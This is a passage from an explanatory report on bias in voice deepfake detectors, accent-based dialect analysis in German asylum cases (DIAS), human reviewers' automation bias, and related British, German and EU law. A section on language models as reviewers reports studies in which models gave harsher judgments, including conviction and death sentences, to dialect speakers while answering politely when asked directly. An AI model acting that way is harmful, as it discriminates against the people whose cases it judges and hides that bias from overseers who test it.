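In *SCDF*, Staněk, Srna and colleagues (2025) used speeches from the European Parliament to build a collection of recordings for studying bias. It covers 50 speakers, five men and five women in each of five languages. Nearly all of its roughly 237,000 recordings are fakes that four programs generated from the speakers' voices. Three of the five detectors the researchers tested made the most errors on German.

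When the researchers analysed real and fake recordings separately, the scores for the fakes differed significantly between languages for every detector, but the scores for the real recordings did not. In this collection, language affected how easily a cloned voice escaped detection, but there was no clear sign that it affected which real speakers came under suspicion. With only 250 real recordings per language, from ten people, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

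Four of the five detectors also had their highest error rate on speakers aged 70 or over, and the researchers conclude that detectors are more likely to miss fakes of older people's voices. Yadav and colleagues found more false positives among teenagers and people in their sixties, so detectors may be more likely both to flag older people's real voices and to miss fake ones. *SCDF* does not cover accent, but it suggests adding data on whether each person is a native speaker.

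### What causes the gaps between men and women

Studies disagree about whether detectors wrongly flag men or women more often. Most of the detectors in *FairSSD* flagged real men more often, and PS3DT's false positive rate was 40 points higher for American men in their thirties than for women of the same age. In *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila, 2026), both detectors flagged real women more often, by 7.8 and 5.4 points, although the training data had balanced numbers of men and women.

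The later paper *What You Train Is What You Get* (Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the training data could explain the disagreement. The researchers trained 384 detectors, each on one of 32 kinds of fake, and varied the proportions of men and women in the training data. For 31 of the 32 kinds, error rates were higher for the sex with less training data. Detectors trained only on women had average error rates of 2.8% for women and 4.7% for men. Detectors trained only on men averaged 5.1% for women and 2.8% for men.

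| Training data | Average gap in equal error rate |
|---|---|
| All the women's recordings, none of the men's | 1.9 points |
| All the women's, a quarter of the men's | 1.9 points |
| All the women's, half of the men's | 1.0 points |
| All the women's, three quarters of the men's | 0.4 points |
| All of both | 0.3 points |

These figures are for detectors built on WavLM, a large model already trained on 94,000 hours of speech. Even with balanced data, 20 of the 32 detectors had a gap. With a simpler representation of the sound, balancing removed nearly all of the gap. The researchers think the large model had learned differences between men's and women's voices before anyone trained it to spot fakes. This would also explain how their earlier detectors could be biased after balanced training.

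The gaps were small compared with the WavLM detectors' errors on kinds of fake that were missing from their training. Error rates on those fakes were 30% to 32% for both sexes, whatever the training mix. The same people may have appeared in both the training and test recordings, so results on familiar fakes could be too good.

In the earlier study, using a separate threshold for each sex reduced the gap in false positive rates from 7.8 to 3.6 points for one detector and from 5.4 to 1.4 for the other. No choice of threshold could change the gap in equal error rate in the later study, because researchers calculate that rate at each group's own best threshold. Separate thresholds can spread wrongful flags more evenly, but they can't make a detector better at recognising real women or real men. The bank must also choose a threshold for each caller, and a bank that chose by recorded gender would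 apply the wrong one to someone like Enok Ripley.

If accent affects detectors the way sex does, a detector should do worse on accents that are scarce in its training data. Estevez and Ferrer's results on voice checks fit that prediction. Testing it for fake-voice detectors would take an experiment that varies the mix of accents as this one varied the mix of men and women.

### How few studies test accent

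Among these detector studies, only Yadav and colleagues report, by accent, how often detectors flag real speakers as fake. *AUDDT* gives a single accuracy figure for accented speech, and the Brazilian and European collections use region and language instead of accent. Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila mention another study that found gaps between accents, and larger gaps when the training data was unbalanced. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that studies of detectors rarely measure how errors fall across groups.

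Tests of voice checks have covered accent somewhat more, but mostly with public research models. A bank may use a different model, retrain it on its own calls or ask another question after a failed check. The studies give good reason to expect unequal errors, but they don't show how many customers a particular bank wrongly turns away.

Some researchers want detectors to pay more attention to accent, as in *Synthetic speech detection in Brazilian Portuguese through accent-related features* (2026). This is reasonable if cloning programs reproduce accents badly, and Yang and colleagues found some evidence that they do. Their 67 listeners thought that clones of accented speakers sounded less like the original person than clones of standard speakers did, and found accented speech easier to understand after cloning. A clone may therefore have lost some of its speaker's accent. But a detector that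 treats an unusual mixture of accent features as a sign of cloning relies on assumptions about how real people sound, and someone who has moved from one region to another may have the same mixture.

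## Does a second reviewer catch the mistake?

BAMF answers criticism of DIAS by stressing that the software only supports its officials, who make the decision. The Home Office likewise forbids decisions based on a language report alone. How much this protects a truthful applicant depends on how many wrong flags the official notices:

share of truthful people wrongly rejected = false positive rate × share of wrong flags the reviewer upholds

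If a test flags 15% of truthful people and the reviewer upholds one wrong flag in five, the agency wrongly rejects 3% of them. If the reviewer upholds nine in ten, the agency wrongly rejects 13.5%, and the review corrects few of the test's mistakes. BAMF says it has no error rate for DIAS, so it cannot know how many wrong flags its officials uphold. The evidence has to come from experiments on how people judge voices and how they use advice.

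### Do people believe speakers with an accent less?

Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, played recordings of 45 trivia statements, such as "Ants don't sleep", to thirty native speakers of American English. Three of the recorded speakers were native, three had a mild foreign accent and three had a heavy one. The listeners marked how true each statement seemed on a 14-centimetre line. Their marks averaged 7.59 cm for native speakers, 6.95 cm for mild accents and 6.84 cm for heavy ones, so both accented groups scored lower than native speakers by about 5% of the line.

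To rule out prejudice, Lev-Ari and Keysar first had each listener read out statements that the experimenter had written, so the listeners knew that the other speakers were only reading too. They concluded that people mistake the effort of understanding an accent for a sign that a statement is false. In a second experiment, they told 27 listeners about this possible effect. These listeners believed mildly accented speakers as much as native ones, but still rated heavily accented speakers lower, at 6.90 cm against 7.47 cm.

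Several later studies did not find the effect. Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, tested 65 students with a similar method and found no difference. They also added background noise to a native speaker's recordings, which made the statements harder to understand but no less believable. That counts against the explanation based on effort, although only 12 to 26 people took part in each noise test.

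In a 2021 study by Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari, 220 British listeners were less likely to believe statements read with a Polish accent. The gap shrank if they had first listened to eight short stories in that accent. Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, repeated the study with the same recordings and 216 listeners, and found that neither accent nor prior listening affected belief. Prior listening did not improve comprehension either, so it is still unclear whether people doubt speech they struggle to understand.

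*Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) tested statements read by twenty native speakers of Italian and twenty foreign speakers from 16 countries. Each of the 60 listeners heard only one group, so they couldn't compare the two. On a six-point scale for credibility, statements heard for the first time scored 3.58 from native speakers and 3.50 from foreign speakers, a difference that could easily be chance. Ten other people rated the speakers' honesty out of seven and gave the foreign speakers 4.14 and the native speakers 4.72, so people can think a speaker sounds less honest and still believe what the speaker reads out.

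An asylum interview is closer to the second kind of judgment, because the official has to decide whether a person is honest about their own life. The research on such judgments is less reassuring. According to the review in *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception*, observers tend to think that people speaking a second language are lying and that native speakers are telling the truth. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* summarises research in which people found eyewitnesses with a foreign accent less truthful, and notes that accent bias is stronger when the accent belongs to a stigmatised group. But in an experiment for the master's thesis *Telaffuzda Kaybolmak* (Kuyucu, 2025), listeners rated speakers with non-standard accents as more truthful, apparently because they seemed warmer.

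An official who listens through an interpreter mostly judges the interpreter's words, so this bias should matter more when an applicant speaks the official's language or a customer phones a bank.

These experiments concern accents that listeners dislike or find difficult, rather than accents they don't expect. *The influence of accent on the evaluation of trust-building efforts during conflict* (2024) tested both. Native Hebrew speakers heard a proposal from a Palestinian delegate who spoke Hebrew with either a heavy Arabic accent or no detectable accent. The mismatch between his identity and his unaccented Hebrew did not count against him, and listeners judged him and his proposal more harshly when he had the expected accent. But nobody had asked them whether he was really Palestinian, whereas an official who reads "70% Iraqi" in a Syrian's file is wondering from the start whether the person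 is really Syrian.

### Can a listener check the result by ear?

Few people can place an accent reliably, so a reviewer who listens to the recording may not catch the mistake. *Assessing the Specificity and Accuracy of Accent Judgments by Lay Listeners* reports generally low accuracy for voices from around the United Kingdom, and notes earlier findings that people do better with familiar accents. *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents* (Goodman and Foley, 2025) found that native listeners were better overall at noticing a faked accent, with some variation between groups. A German official who knows no Arabic can therefore check whether a recording is long and clear enough, but not whether the speaker sounds like someone from Deir ez-Zor.

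Accent can also mislead someone trying to recognise an individual voice. Santos, Kapadia and Feinberg (2025), in *Hearing people speak in different accents biases voice discrimination*, used voice cloning to give eight voices British, Polish and Mandarin accents in English, then asked 1,000 people whether pairs of recordings came from the same person. Listeners were good at this, but a shared accent made them about 10% more likely to answer "same person", whether or not that was true. The researchers suggest that people expect a person to have one accent. A bank employee with this expectation would be more likely to doubt a genuine customer whose accent differs from the enrolment recording, and to accept an impostor whose accent matches it.

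People are also poor at detecting cloned voices. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed twelve studies in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* and found that accuracy was mostly between 60% and 80%. Listeners said accent was one of the cues they used, but only one of the studies tested whether the speaker's dialect affected the result.

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, 1,768 volunteers judged clips in an online game, about half of them real. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes but only 64.1% of the real recordings. Of the ten families of voice generator, only the commercial services produced fakes that people misjudged more often than real speech. Native English speakers had no significant advantage, although all the clips were in English.

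Players' accuracy rose from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after more than fifteen, perhaps partly because weaker players gave up sooner. Players saw the right answer after every clip, whereas a bank employee who turns away a caller may never find out who was calling. Players also expected many fakes, which probably made them more suspicious than an employee who rarely meets one.

Even a listener this unreliable can help. In the earlier example of a bank's fake-voice detector, one call in 1,000 used a cloned voice. Per 100,000 calls, that detector flags 90 fakes and 1,998 real callers. If an employee listens to the flagged calls and does as well as the players, the employee clears almost two thirds of the real callers, leaving about 717 blocked, but also lets 26 of the 90 fakes through.

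This calculation assumes that the employee and the detector make unrelated mistakes. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* cites earlier research in which people and detectors tended to make different errors, but preconceptions about accents and noise also misled the human judges. If an unusual accent misleads both the detector and the employee, the second check will clear fewer of the callers who have it.

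### What a machine's advice does to a judgment

The employee in that example formed an opinion independently of the detector, but officials usually see the software's result first, and it can change what they notice. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept such output with too little checking. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

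*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews evidence that police officers followed incorrect advice from algorithms although nobody required them to. It also reports that American judges often departed from the advice but usually made worse decisions when they did. A reviewer therefore needs to know when a program is wrong, as well as being free to disagree with it.

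Some reviewers catch the mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined an American hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where workers saw a computer-generated risk score. They were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They could also check it against separate evidence, the caller's allegations. The paper cites other research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance, and having to answer to others for a decision reduced it.

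A reviewer who distrusts a program can still be influenced by its bias. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of job or loan applicants. Some decided alone, while others got advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned those with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

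Participants followed both programs equally often, but not very closely. Even when the program gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. But people who decided alone favoured women, while those using the generic program favoured men. The generic program also moved choices against Italians. The fair program removed the preference for women but not the bias by nationality. In interviews afterwards, professionals asked for guidance on when to override a program and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

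Reviewers can rely heavily on AI advice. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose whom to interview from candidates whose names and affiliations signalled their race. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, but when the simulated AI advice favoured one group, people's choices did too.

People may also give more weight to advice that confirms a prejudice, which researchers call selective adherence. In one pair of experiments, participants assessed teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They did not trust an algorithm more than a human expert, but with either source, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with Dutch civil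 servants, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits had made them more careful.

Selective adherence would be a particular danger in asylum cases. An official who believes that many people falsely claim to be Syrian may accept an "Iraqi" result as confirmation in one file and dismiss an equally doubtful "Levantine" result in another. No published experiment with DIAS has tested this.

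### What German officials know about the software

Good information about a tool's reliability can improve how people use it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and members of the public responded to advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers less often than the public. They also paid more attention to signs that the advice was reliable, such as error rates and testing, than to whether it came from a machine. The paper suggests their training as a possible reason but does not test it.

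BAMF's officials have less evidence to work with than the hotline workers, who had the caller's account. According to Verfassungsblog, BAMF does not properly train staff in how DIAS works or its limits, and gives them no specific training on automation bias or selective adherence. The agency could not say precisely how officials weigh the report in the final decision, and the report may sometimes count for very little. But the article adds that, apart from the applicant's own statements, dialect is often the only reliable information about origin. An official with no other evidence has little reason to overrule the software.

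The interview could supply such evidence if the official asks where the applicant grew up and who lived there. But if the official plans the interview around the DIAS result, an applicant who has never visited Iraq might seem evasive when he answers questions about it hesitantly.

### Could a language model do the review?

An agency might ask an AI model to look for mistakes, since it can read a long file quickly. But older models reacted to dialect in ways that would make them poor judges. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave several models, including GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English (*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, 2024). The models associated the writers of the African American English texts with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In invented criminal cases, the models more often chose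 conviction and the death penalty for these writers.

When the researchers asked the models about Black people directly, the answers were much more positive. Training on human feedback had made the open prejudice less visible without removing the reaction to dialect. An agency that checked a model only by asking it about a group could therefore miss the problem.

Those models are several generations old. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) reports similar bias in newer ones. The models linked dialect speakers with negative traits, and the bias was stronger when the prompt stated that someone spoke a dialect than when the text itself was in dialect. A DIAS report in a case file makes that kind of statement. But prejudice against German dialects is weak evidence of how a model would treat Iraqi or Levantine Arabic,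 and neither study had models judge whether the speaker was lying. The agency would have to test its own model on case files that differ only in the dialect result.

A text model also cannot check the dialect label, because it has no access to the recording. It could still flag that an applicant from near the Iraqi border might be expected to speak Iraqi-type Arabic, if it has information about the region and its input doesn't include the claim that Syrians speak Levantine. A model that processes sound could examine the recording, but it would need the same testing on unfamiliar speakers as a dialect classifier.

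### Which mistakes a reviewer can remove

In the earlier example of 1,000 truthful Syrians, about half of the 255 wrong flags came from the software's labelling errors, and the rest came from officials expecting every Syrian to sound Levantine. A reviewer's knowledge determines which of these errors they can correct.

| Reviewer | Levantine speaker mislabelled by the software | Iraqi-type speaker from eastern Syria |
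|---|---|---|
| Reads only the DIAS result | Upholds the flag | Upholds the flag |
| Knows the dialects but expects all Syrians to sound Levantine | Can clear the person | Upholds the flag |
| Knows eastern Syria but no Arabic | Has no way to hear the error | Can clear the person |
| Knows both the dialects and where people speak them | Can clear the person | Can clear the person |

The mistake is hardest to notice when a second reviewer repeats it. A fluent Arabic speaker listens to the man from the border, agrees that he sounds Iraqi and signs the report. The case file then seems to contain two independent findings against him, but both rely on the same wrong idea of how Syrians speak. If the reviewer saw the software's result before listening, even their agreement about the dialect is weaker evidence than it seems.

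## What can a wrongly flagged person do?

If neither the software nor the reviewer catches a wrong flag, the flagged person has to get it corrected. They must find out about the flag, learn what it is based on and persuade someone that it is wrong, often within days or weeks and through an interpreter.

### What a false flag costs

An asylum applicant can lose protection altogether. Officials assess the danger of return to a particular country, so a Syrian they mistake for an Iraqi has to show that he would be in danger in Iraq, where he may never have lived, and they may try to send him there. Linguists writing in The Conversation mention reports that Britain may have "wrongly deported" hundreds of Somalis to Kenya or Tanzania because Sprakab's analysts did not recognise their dialect, Bajuni, though nobody has established the true number.

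A wrong flag that leads officials to suspect lying can also leave a person less time to disprove it. EU asylum rules let states fast-track claims from people they think have deliberately misled them about their nationality, and people refused this way generally get shorter deadlines and weaker protection from removal during an appeal. In Britain, someone the Home Office decides has used deception in an application can face a ten-year bar on most visas.

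A wrongly flagged bank customer first loses access to their money. BMO, for example, locked Enok Ripley's account for about a month. British banks also share suspected fraud cases through a database run by Cifas. A record can stay there for six years and lead other banks to refuse the customer an account. A failed voice check should not be enough for a record, because Cifas requires clear evidence of fraud. But a customer may not learn about a record until another bank turns them down.

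### Britain's English-test cases

The largest known set of accusations based on voice analysis relied on matching voices, not on judging whether candidates had the accent expected of them. In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* showed stand-ins in London taking an English test in place of foreign students. The test was TOEIC, run by the American company Educational Testing Service (ETS), and students used it to extend their visas. ETS then searched its recordings for the same voice under several candidates' names, and two trained listeners had to confirm any match the software found.

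The National Audit Office (2019) reported in *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* that ETS classed 58% of 58,458 British tests as "invalid", meaning it had found a match. ETS classed another 39% as "questionable", largely because of irregularities at the test centre. The Home Office acted against the visas of people with invalid results and offered many of those with questionable results another test. By the end of March 2019, the Home Office had forcibly removed about 2,500 people, and about 7,200 others had left.

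The Home Office began cancelling visas before obtaining its own expert opinion on the voice matching. In 2016 its expert, the phonetician Peter French, estimated that less than 1% of the results were false positives, if the method had worked as well as it did in ETS's trials. One per cent of the invalid results would be about 340 people. By March 2019 students had won about 3,600 of 12,500 appeals. This does not refute the estimate, because an appeal could succeed on other grounds, such as family life in Britain.

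French's estimate covers errors in matching but not recordings filed under the wrong name, which would produce a correct match and a false accusation. Some students obtained their recordings and heard a stranger. Either they had sent a stand-in or someone had attached the wrong file to their name, so the recording alone could not clear them.

Accent may still have affected the matching, because two people with the same accent can sound like one person, as in the earlier experiment with cloned voices. ETS's listeners compared many candidates who shared a first language, but they had training, unlike the volunteers in that experiment.

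The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, changed its view of the evidence. In *SM and Qadir* (2016) it believed two students and found "multiple frailties" in the Home Office's general evidence. But in *DK and RK* (2022) it examined the matching again and found it strong enough to require an answer from anyone whose test ETS had attributed to a stand-in. In *Ahsan* (2017) the Court of Appeal accepted that an appeal from abroad would not be an effective remedy if the student could not give oral evidence.

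An accused student therefore has to persuade a judge in person, for example by describing the journey to the test centre and the test itself. Speaking good English helps less than one might expect because, as another tribunal observed in 2016, people who speak English well may have other reasons to cheat.

The students had one legal advantage over an asylum applicant, because the Home Office had to prove fraud. An asylum applicant has to show that his account is credible, so a mismatch flag can defeat his claim even if nobody proves he lied.

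### What a language expert may tell a British court

For asylum applicants in Britain, the leading authority is the Supreme Court's 2014 judgment in *MN and KY*. The two applicants said they were Somalis from a persecuted minority, the Benadiri. Sprakab reported that their speech pointed to Kenya, and the Home Office refused them asylum. They won in Scotland's highest civil court, and the Supreme Court dismissed the Home Office's appeal.

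The decision depended partly on what an expert may give an opinion about. A Sprakab analyst had also commented on whether the applicants' accounts were believable, which the court called "wholly inappropriate", according to The Conversation, because he had no expertise for such a judgment. A linguist may describe someone's speech and explain which communities use it, but the judge decides whether the person is telling the truth, after considering everything else in the case. An analyst who knows a region well can point out a wrong street name, but only if the report shows where that knowledge comes from.

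The court also asked how the analysts could place the speakers with such certainty. Earlier tribunal guidance had treated a Sprakab report as so strong that "little more" was needed to justify a conclusion. The Supreme Court found this "unduly prescriptive and potentially misleading", told tribunals to assess the reasoning and expertise behind each report, and called for a review of the guidance.

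The judgment did not exclude such reports. Matras describes the British rulings of 2012 to 2014 as ambivalent because the courts accepted that Sprakab was qualified in principle but criticised its obscure credentials and its "advocacy role" for the Home Office. The practical gain for applicants is that they can challenge a report's contents, for instance by pointing out that it lists *xarin* as foreign to Syria but cites no evidence from Syria.

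A wrongly flagged person's best option is usually a counter-analysis by another linguist. Matras's team wrote counter-analyses for several dozen appeals between 2014 and 2020, and as far as he knows the applicants won them all. Lawyers have little reason to submit an analysis that harms their client, though, so this record doesn't show how many refused applicants would win.

Matras cites the linguist Peter Patrick's point that, in some jurisdictions, linguists who challenge government reports must qualify as expert witnesses, while the people who write those reports need not. An applicant who relies on legal aid, or has no lawyer, may struggle to find and pay a qualified linguist before the hearing.

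### Answering a DIAS result in Germany

The German test has a legal basis in section 16 of the Asylum Act. Applicants learn about the test at registration, but Verfassungsblog calls the information scarce and rudimentary. They may object to the result and offer other evidence in their asylum interview, but they cannot find out how the software reached the result or how much it influenced the decision.

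BAMF orders a linguist's report only in exceptional cases, so the applicant usually has to work out what went wrong. The evidence they need depends on the mistake.

| Possible mistake | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The recording was too short or unclear | The length of speech in the DIAS report, and the recording itself |
| The applicant spoke formal Arabic or a second language | The recording, or a new one in the language of his home |
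| The software chose the wrong dialect | A linguist who knows the dialect |
| The dialect is right, but the official expected another | Research on how people speak in his home district |
| The applicant learned to speak somewhere else | A consistent account of where he lived and with whom, supported by relatives or school records |

The man from the Syrian-Iraqi border needs the fourth kind of evidence. A dialect map could help him more than a new recording or a linguist's opinion, if he could show he came from that district. An applicant who complains only that the software is unreliable may miss the better argument, which is that it described his speech correctly and people from his district speak that way.

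The applicant can make these arguments only if he learns of the result in time. A lawyer can inspect the case file, and data protection law entitles people to a copy of data about them, but the interview may be over by then. If the interviewer asks detailed questions about Iraq without mentioning the DIAS report, the applicant cannot tell which suspicion he needs to answer.

A refused applicant can go to an administrative court, which must investigate the facts itself and can order an expert report. MiGAZIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Asylverfahren* (2026) reports that 5,338 people whom BAMF had refused received protection after all in the first half of 2026, 3,529 through court rulings and 1,809 because BAMF changed its decision. The figures cover every reason for refusal, so they don't show how many of these people DIAS had flagged.

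Yet according to Verfassungsblog, no court case about DIAS was pending in June 2026. Applicants may reject its results and still not sue. An applicant who cannot see how much the report counted in the decision will find it hard to challenge the report in court. He may also care more about winning protection than about getting a ruling on the software.

A wrongly flagged person could model a challenge on a 2023 case in which Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled that BAMF may not routinely search applicants' phones at registration without first considering less intrusive ways to establish their identity. BAMF also uses DIAS at registration, before the interview in which applicants could explain their background. But describing a picture for two minutes reveals far less about someone's private life than a phone search does, so a court might well consider DIAS proportionate. A challenge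 based on the software's unknown error rate would probably be stronger.

### Germany's bill on AI in migration administration

Germany's bill on AI in migration administration, the KIMVG, is not yet law. The cabinet adopted it on 29 July 2026, and parliament's interior committee heard experts on 23 November. Three days later, *Automatisiert ins Risiko* described the bill as still under discussion in the Bundestag.

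The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) would give authorities three main powers. They could use personal data from asylum and residence cases to develop AI systems and other software. They could analyse completed cases by computer to find patterns in past decisions. They could also automatically compare a statement with public information on the internet if they had concrete reasons to doubt it.

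The first power appears to cover speech recordings, since it extends to sensitive data that the authorities collected under the Asylum Act. BAMF has already trained DIAS on anonymised recordings of applicants. The government argues that developers may sometimes need data that identify people, partly because names can indicate regional origin and religion.

The third power could make a mismatch flag more consequential. If an official treated "70% Iraqi" as a concrete reason to doubt that a man was Syrian, BAMF could search for him online. The search might find old photographs from his school in Deir ez-Zor that support his claim, but it might also find someone in Baghdad with the same name. The bill requires officials to assess the results themselves and to document the search, which gives a lawyer a record to examine.

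The analysis of past cases could extend the logic of accent tests to names. One of the government's sample questions, quoted in *Automatisiert ins Risiko*, is whether people with certain names typically come from a certain region. The bill forbids authorities to use the results to profile individuals. But an official who learns that a surname is typical of Iraq could hardly forget this when a Syrian with that surname sits in front of him.

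The argument for the bill is that it would make procedures faster and decisions more uniform. Joscha Rasch of Hesse's interior ministry told the committee that authorities need existing case data to develop tools that do this. Welfens, Flesch and Quante (2026) acknowledge in *Germany's Draft Law on AI in Migration Raises Rights and Bias Concerns* that long procedures burden applicants as well as officials, but they object that the government justifies the bill with rising numbers of applications when asylum applications have fallen sharply since 2023.

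Under the bill, officials remain responsible for every decision, and authorities must prevent "discriminatory algorithms" from developing or being used. At the hearing, Eric Töpfer of the German Institute for Human Rights pointed out that the text does not explain how to measure discrimination or who should check for it (Nicolaus 2026, *KI in Asylverfahren*). A dialect test, for example, could have the same false positive rate for Syrians and Iraqis and still flag eastern Syrians far more often than people from Damascus. Whether it discriminated would depend on which groups the authority compared.

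In *DVD-Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines KIMVG*, the German data protection association's response to an earlier draft of the bill, Weichert (2026) calls for regular checks by outside bodies. The bill provides for an evaluation at least every five years after a system starts operating, so the wait could be much longer than the two weeks an applicant has to appeal.

The critics' most useful proposal for a wrongly flagged person is for authorities to tell applicants, before a decision, whether and how AI played a part, so that they can correct mistakes. More than thirty organisations want this. Franziska Görlitz of the Society for Civil Rights (GFF) warned that without more transparency, even courts may be unable to review faulty decisions effectively.

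### What EU law gives the applicant

Three rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights matter most, and Verfassungsblog applies each to DIAS. Article 8 requires personal data to be processed fairly, and fairness is doubtful if the training data are out of date. It also entitles people to see data about themselves and have errors corrected. Article 21 prohibits discrimination on grounds that include ethnic origin, language and membership of a national minority. People from border regions, members of minorities and those who have lived in several countries could argue that the software disadvantages them. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy and a fair trial, but these mean little to someone who cannot find out the evidence against them.

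These rights are general, and no court has applied them to DIAS. Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice suggest how one might. In *F* (2018), a case about psychological tests of an asylum seeker's sexual orientation, the court held that authorities may not base a decision solely on an expert's report. It also said such reports should use methods that are reliable by the standards of the international scientific community. A lawyer could ask how BAMF can show that DIAS meets this standard without an error rate. But the tests in *F* were far more intrusive, and BAMF could reply that it treats DIAS as a hint, not as an expert's opinion.

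The second judgment, *SCHUFA* (2023), weakens that reply. The case concerned a German credit agency, and the court decided that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. European data protection law allows such decisions only under certain conditions, with safeguards for the person affected. If officials relied as heavily on DIAS, those conditions might apply even if a person signed the refusal. BAMF cannot state precisely how officials weigh the report, so neither side could easily prove whether they relied on it that heavily.

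The EU's AI Act adds more specific rules, though most of them will come too late for people whom DIAS flags now. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that sort individuals by biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Nationality, ethnic origin and language are not on that list, so a program that only distinguishes Levantine from Iraqi Arabic probably falls outside the ban. A program that used the difference between Baghdad's Christian and Muslim dialects to infer someone's religion could come closer to being banned.

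DIAS is more likely to count as a high-risk system, which the Act permits under conditions. The high-risk list includes systems that categorise people biometrically by sensitive characteristics and systems that help authorities examine asylum applications, including by assessing the reliability of evidence. BAMF might argue that DIAS falls under the Act's exception for systems that do only preparatory work. That exception does not cover systems that profile people, and software that evaluates someone's origin from their voice arguably does so.

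| Rules in the AI Act | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain biometric categorisation | Since 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk rules for asylum systems, as first adopted | From 2 August 2026 |
| The same rules under the postponement that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Older high-risk systems that public authorities use | By 2 August 2030 |

The last date matters most for DIAS, which is older than the Act. The authority would have to comply earlier if it significantly changed the system's design. Retraining the dialect models might not count as a significant change, but replacing the i-vector method with a large speech model probably would.

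Once the high-risk rules apply, authorities will have to tell people when they use such a system in decisions about them. A person will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision and complain to a supervisory authority. Developers will also have to state how accurate the system is, including for particular groups where appropriate. That could produce separate accuracy figures for each dialect, which Germany's government has not published. But developers have to give this information to the authority using the system, not to the applicant, and asylum systems are listed in a non-public part of the EU's register.

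### When a bank or an employer makes the mistake

A bank customer has simpler remedies than an asylum applicant, partly because he can usually prove who he is. In Britain he can complain to the bank, which generally has eight weeks to reply, and then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. He can also ask the bank to remove a wrong fraud record. The Equality Act 2010 covers discrimination by banks on grounds including ethnic or national origin and gender reassignment. If a voice check rejected customers of one origin more often than others, the bank would have to show that the check was a proportionate way of preventing fraud. A single customer rarely has the figures to show such a pattern, so studies like those described earlier could matter in court.

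American law offers the most protection in employment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans companies with at least fifteen employees from discriminating by national origin, and federal regulations extend the ban to discrimination based on the linguistic characteristics of a national origin group. An employer may consider an accent if it materially interferes with the job. In *Fragante v. Honolulu* (1989), a man with a Filipino accent lost his case over a clerk's job because the work required constant conversation with the public.

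An employer who rejects a candidate because her accent doesn't fit her CV could not easily defend the decision on grounds of job performance, since the accent would not affect how well she did the work. The employer might instead claim to have honestly suspected an impostor. The candidate would then have to show that the suspicion was based on her origin, for example because the company had not asked applicants with an American accent for further proof of identity.

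She could also challenge a screening tool that disproportionately rejects people of one national origin. Under a rule Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, she would not have to prove intent. Federal agencies have given such cases low priority since an executive order in April 2025, so she would probably have to bring the lawsuit herself. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973) that Title VII does not prohibit discrimination based on citizenship itself.

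Bank customers have less protection. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by national origin in lending, but a caller locked out of a savings account has not applied for credit. Section 1981, an older civil rights law, guarantees equal rights to make and enforce contracts. The Supreme Court has read it to cover discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics, but the customer must prove that the discrimination was intentional, so a higher error rate for the customer's accent would not be enough.

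## Can the test be made fair?

Legal remedies help people only after a test has wrongly flagged them. Changing the test could prevent some wrong flags, but they have several causes, and a change that removes one can leave the others in place.

### More recordings and more labels

New recordings can reduce labelling errors, such as a program mistaking Dari for Persian, and help models keep up as dialects change. Retraining has raised DIAS's recognition rate for Arabic, and adding recordings of the underrepresented sex narrowed the gap between men and women in the detectors that Fursule and colleagues tested. But progress can be slow. The Sussex Centre for Migration Research noted that as of late 2023 a Kurdish model for DIAS had been in preparation for a couple of years, and in June 2026 the software still did not cover Kurdish.

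Developers also need to know what causes an error before they change the data. In their earlier study, Fursule and colleagues reweighted training data that was already balanced between men and women. In one detector, the gap in false positive rates grew from 7.8 to 12.7 points, and error rates rose for both sexes.

Better recordings cannot correct a wrong idea of how people speak. In the earlier example of 1,000 truthful Syrians, officials who expected everyone to sound Levantine flagged about 255. With perfect software, they would flag all 150 eastern Syrians who speak Iraqi-type Arabic, 22 more from that group than before.

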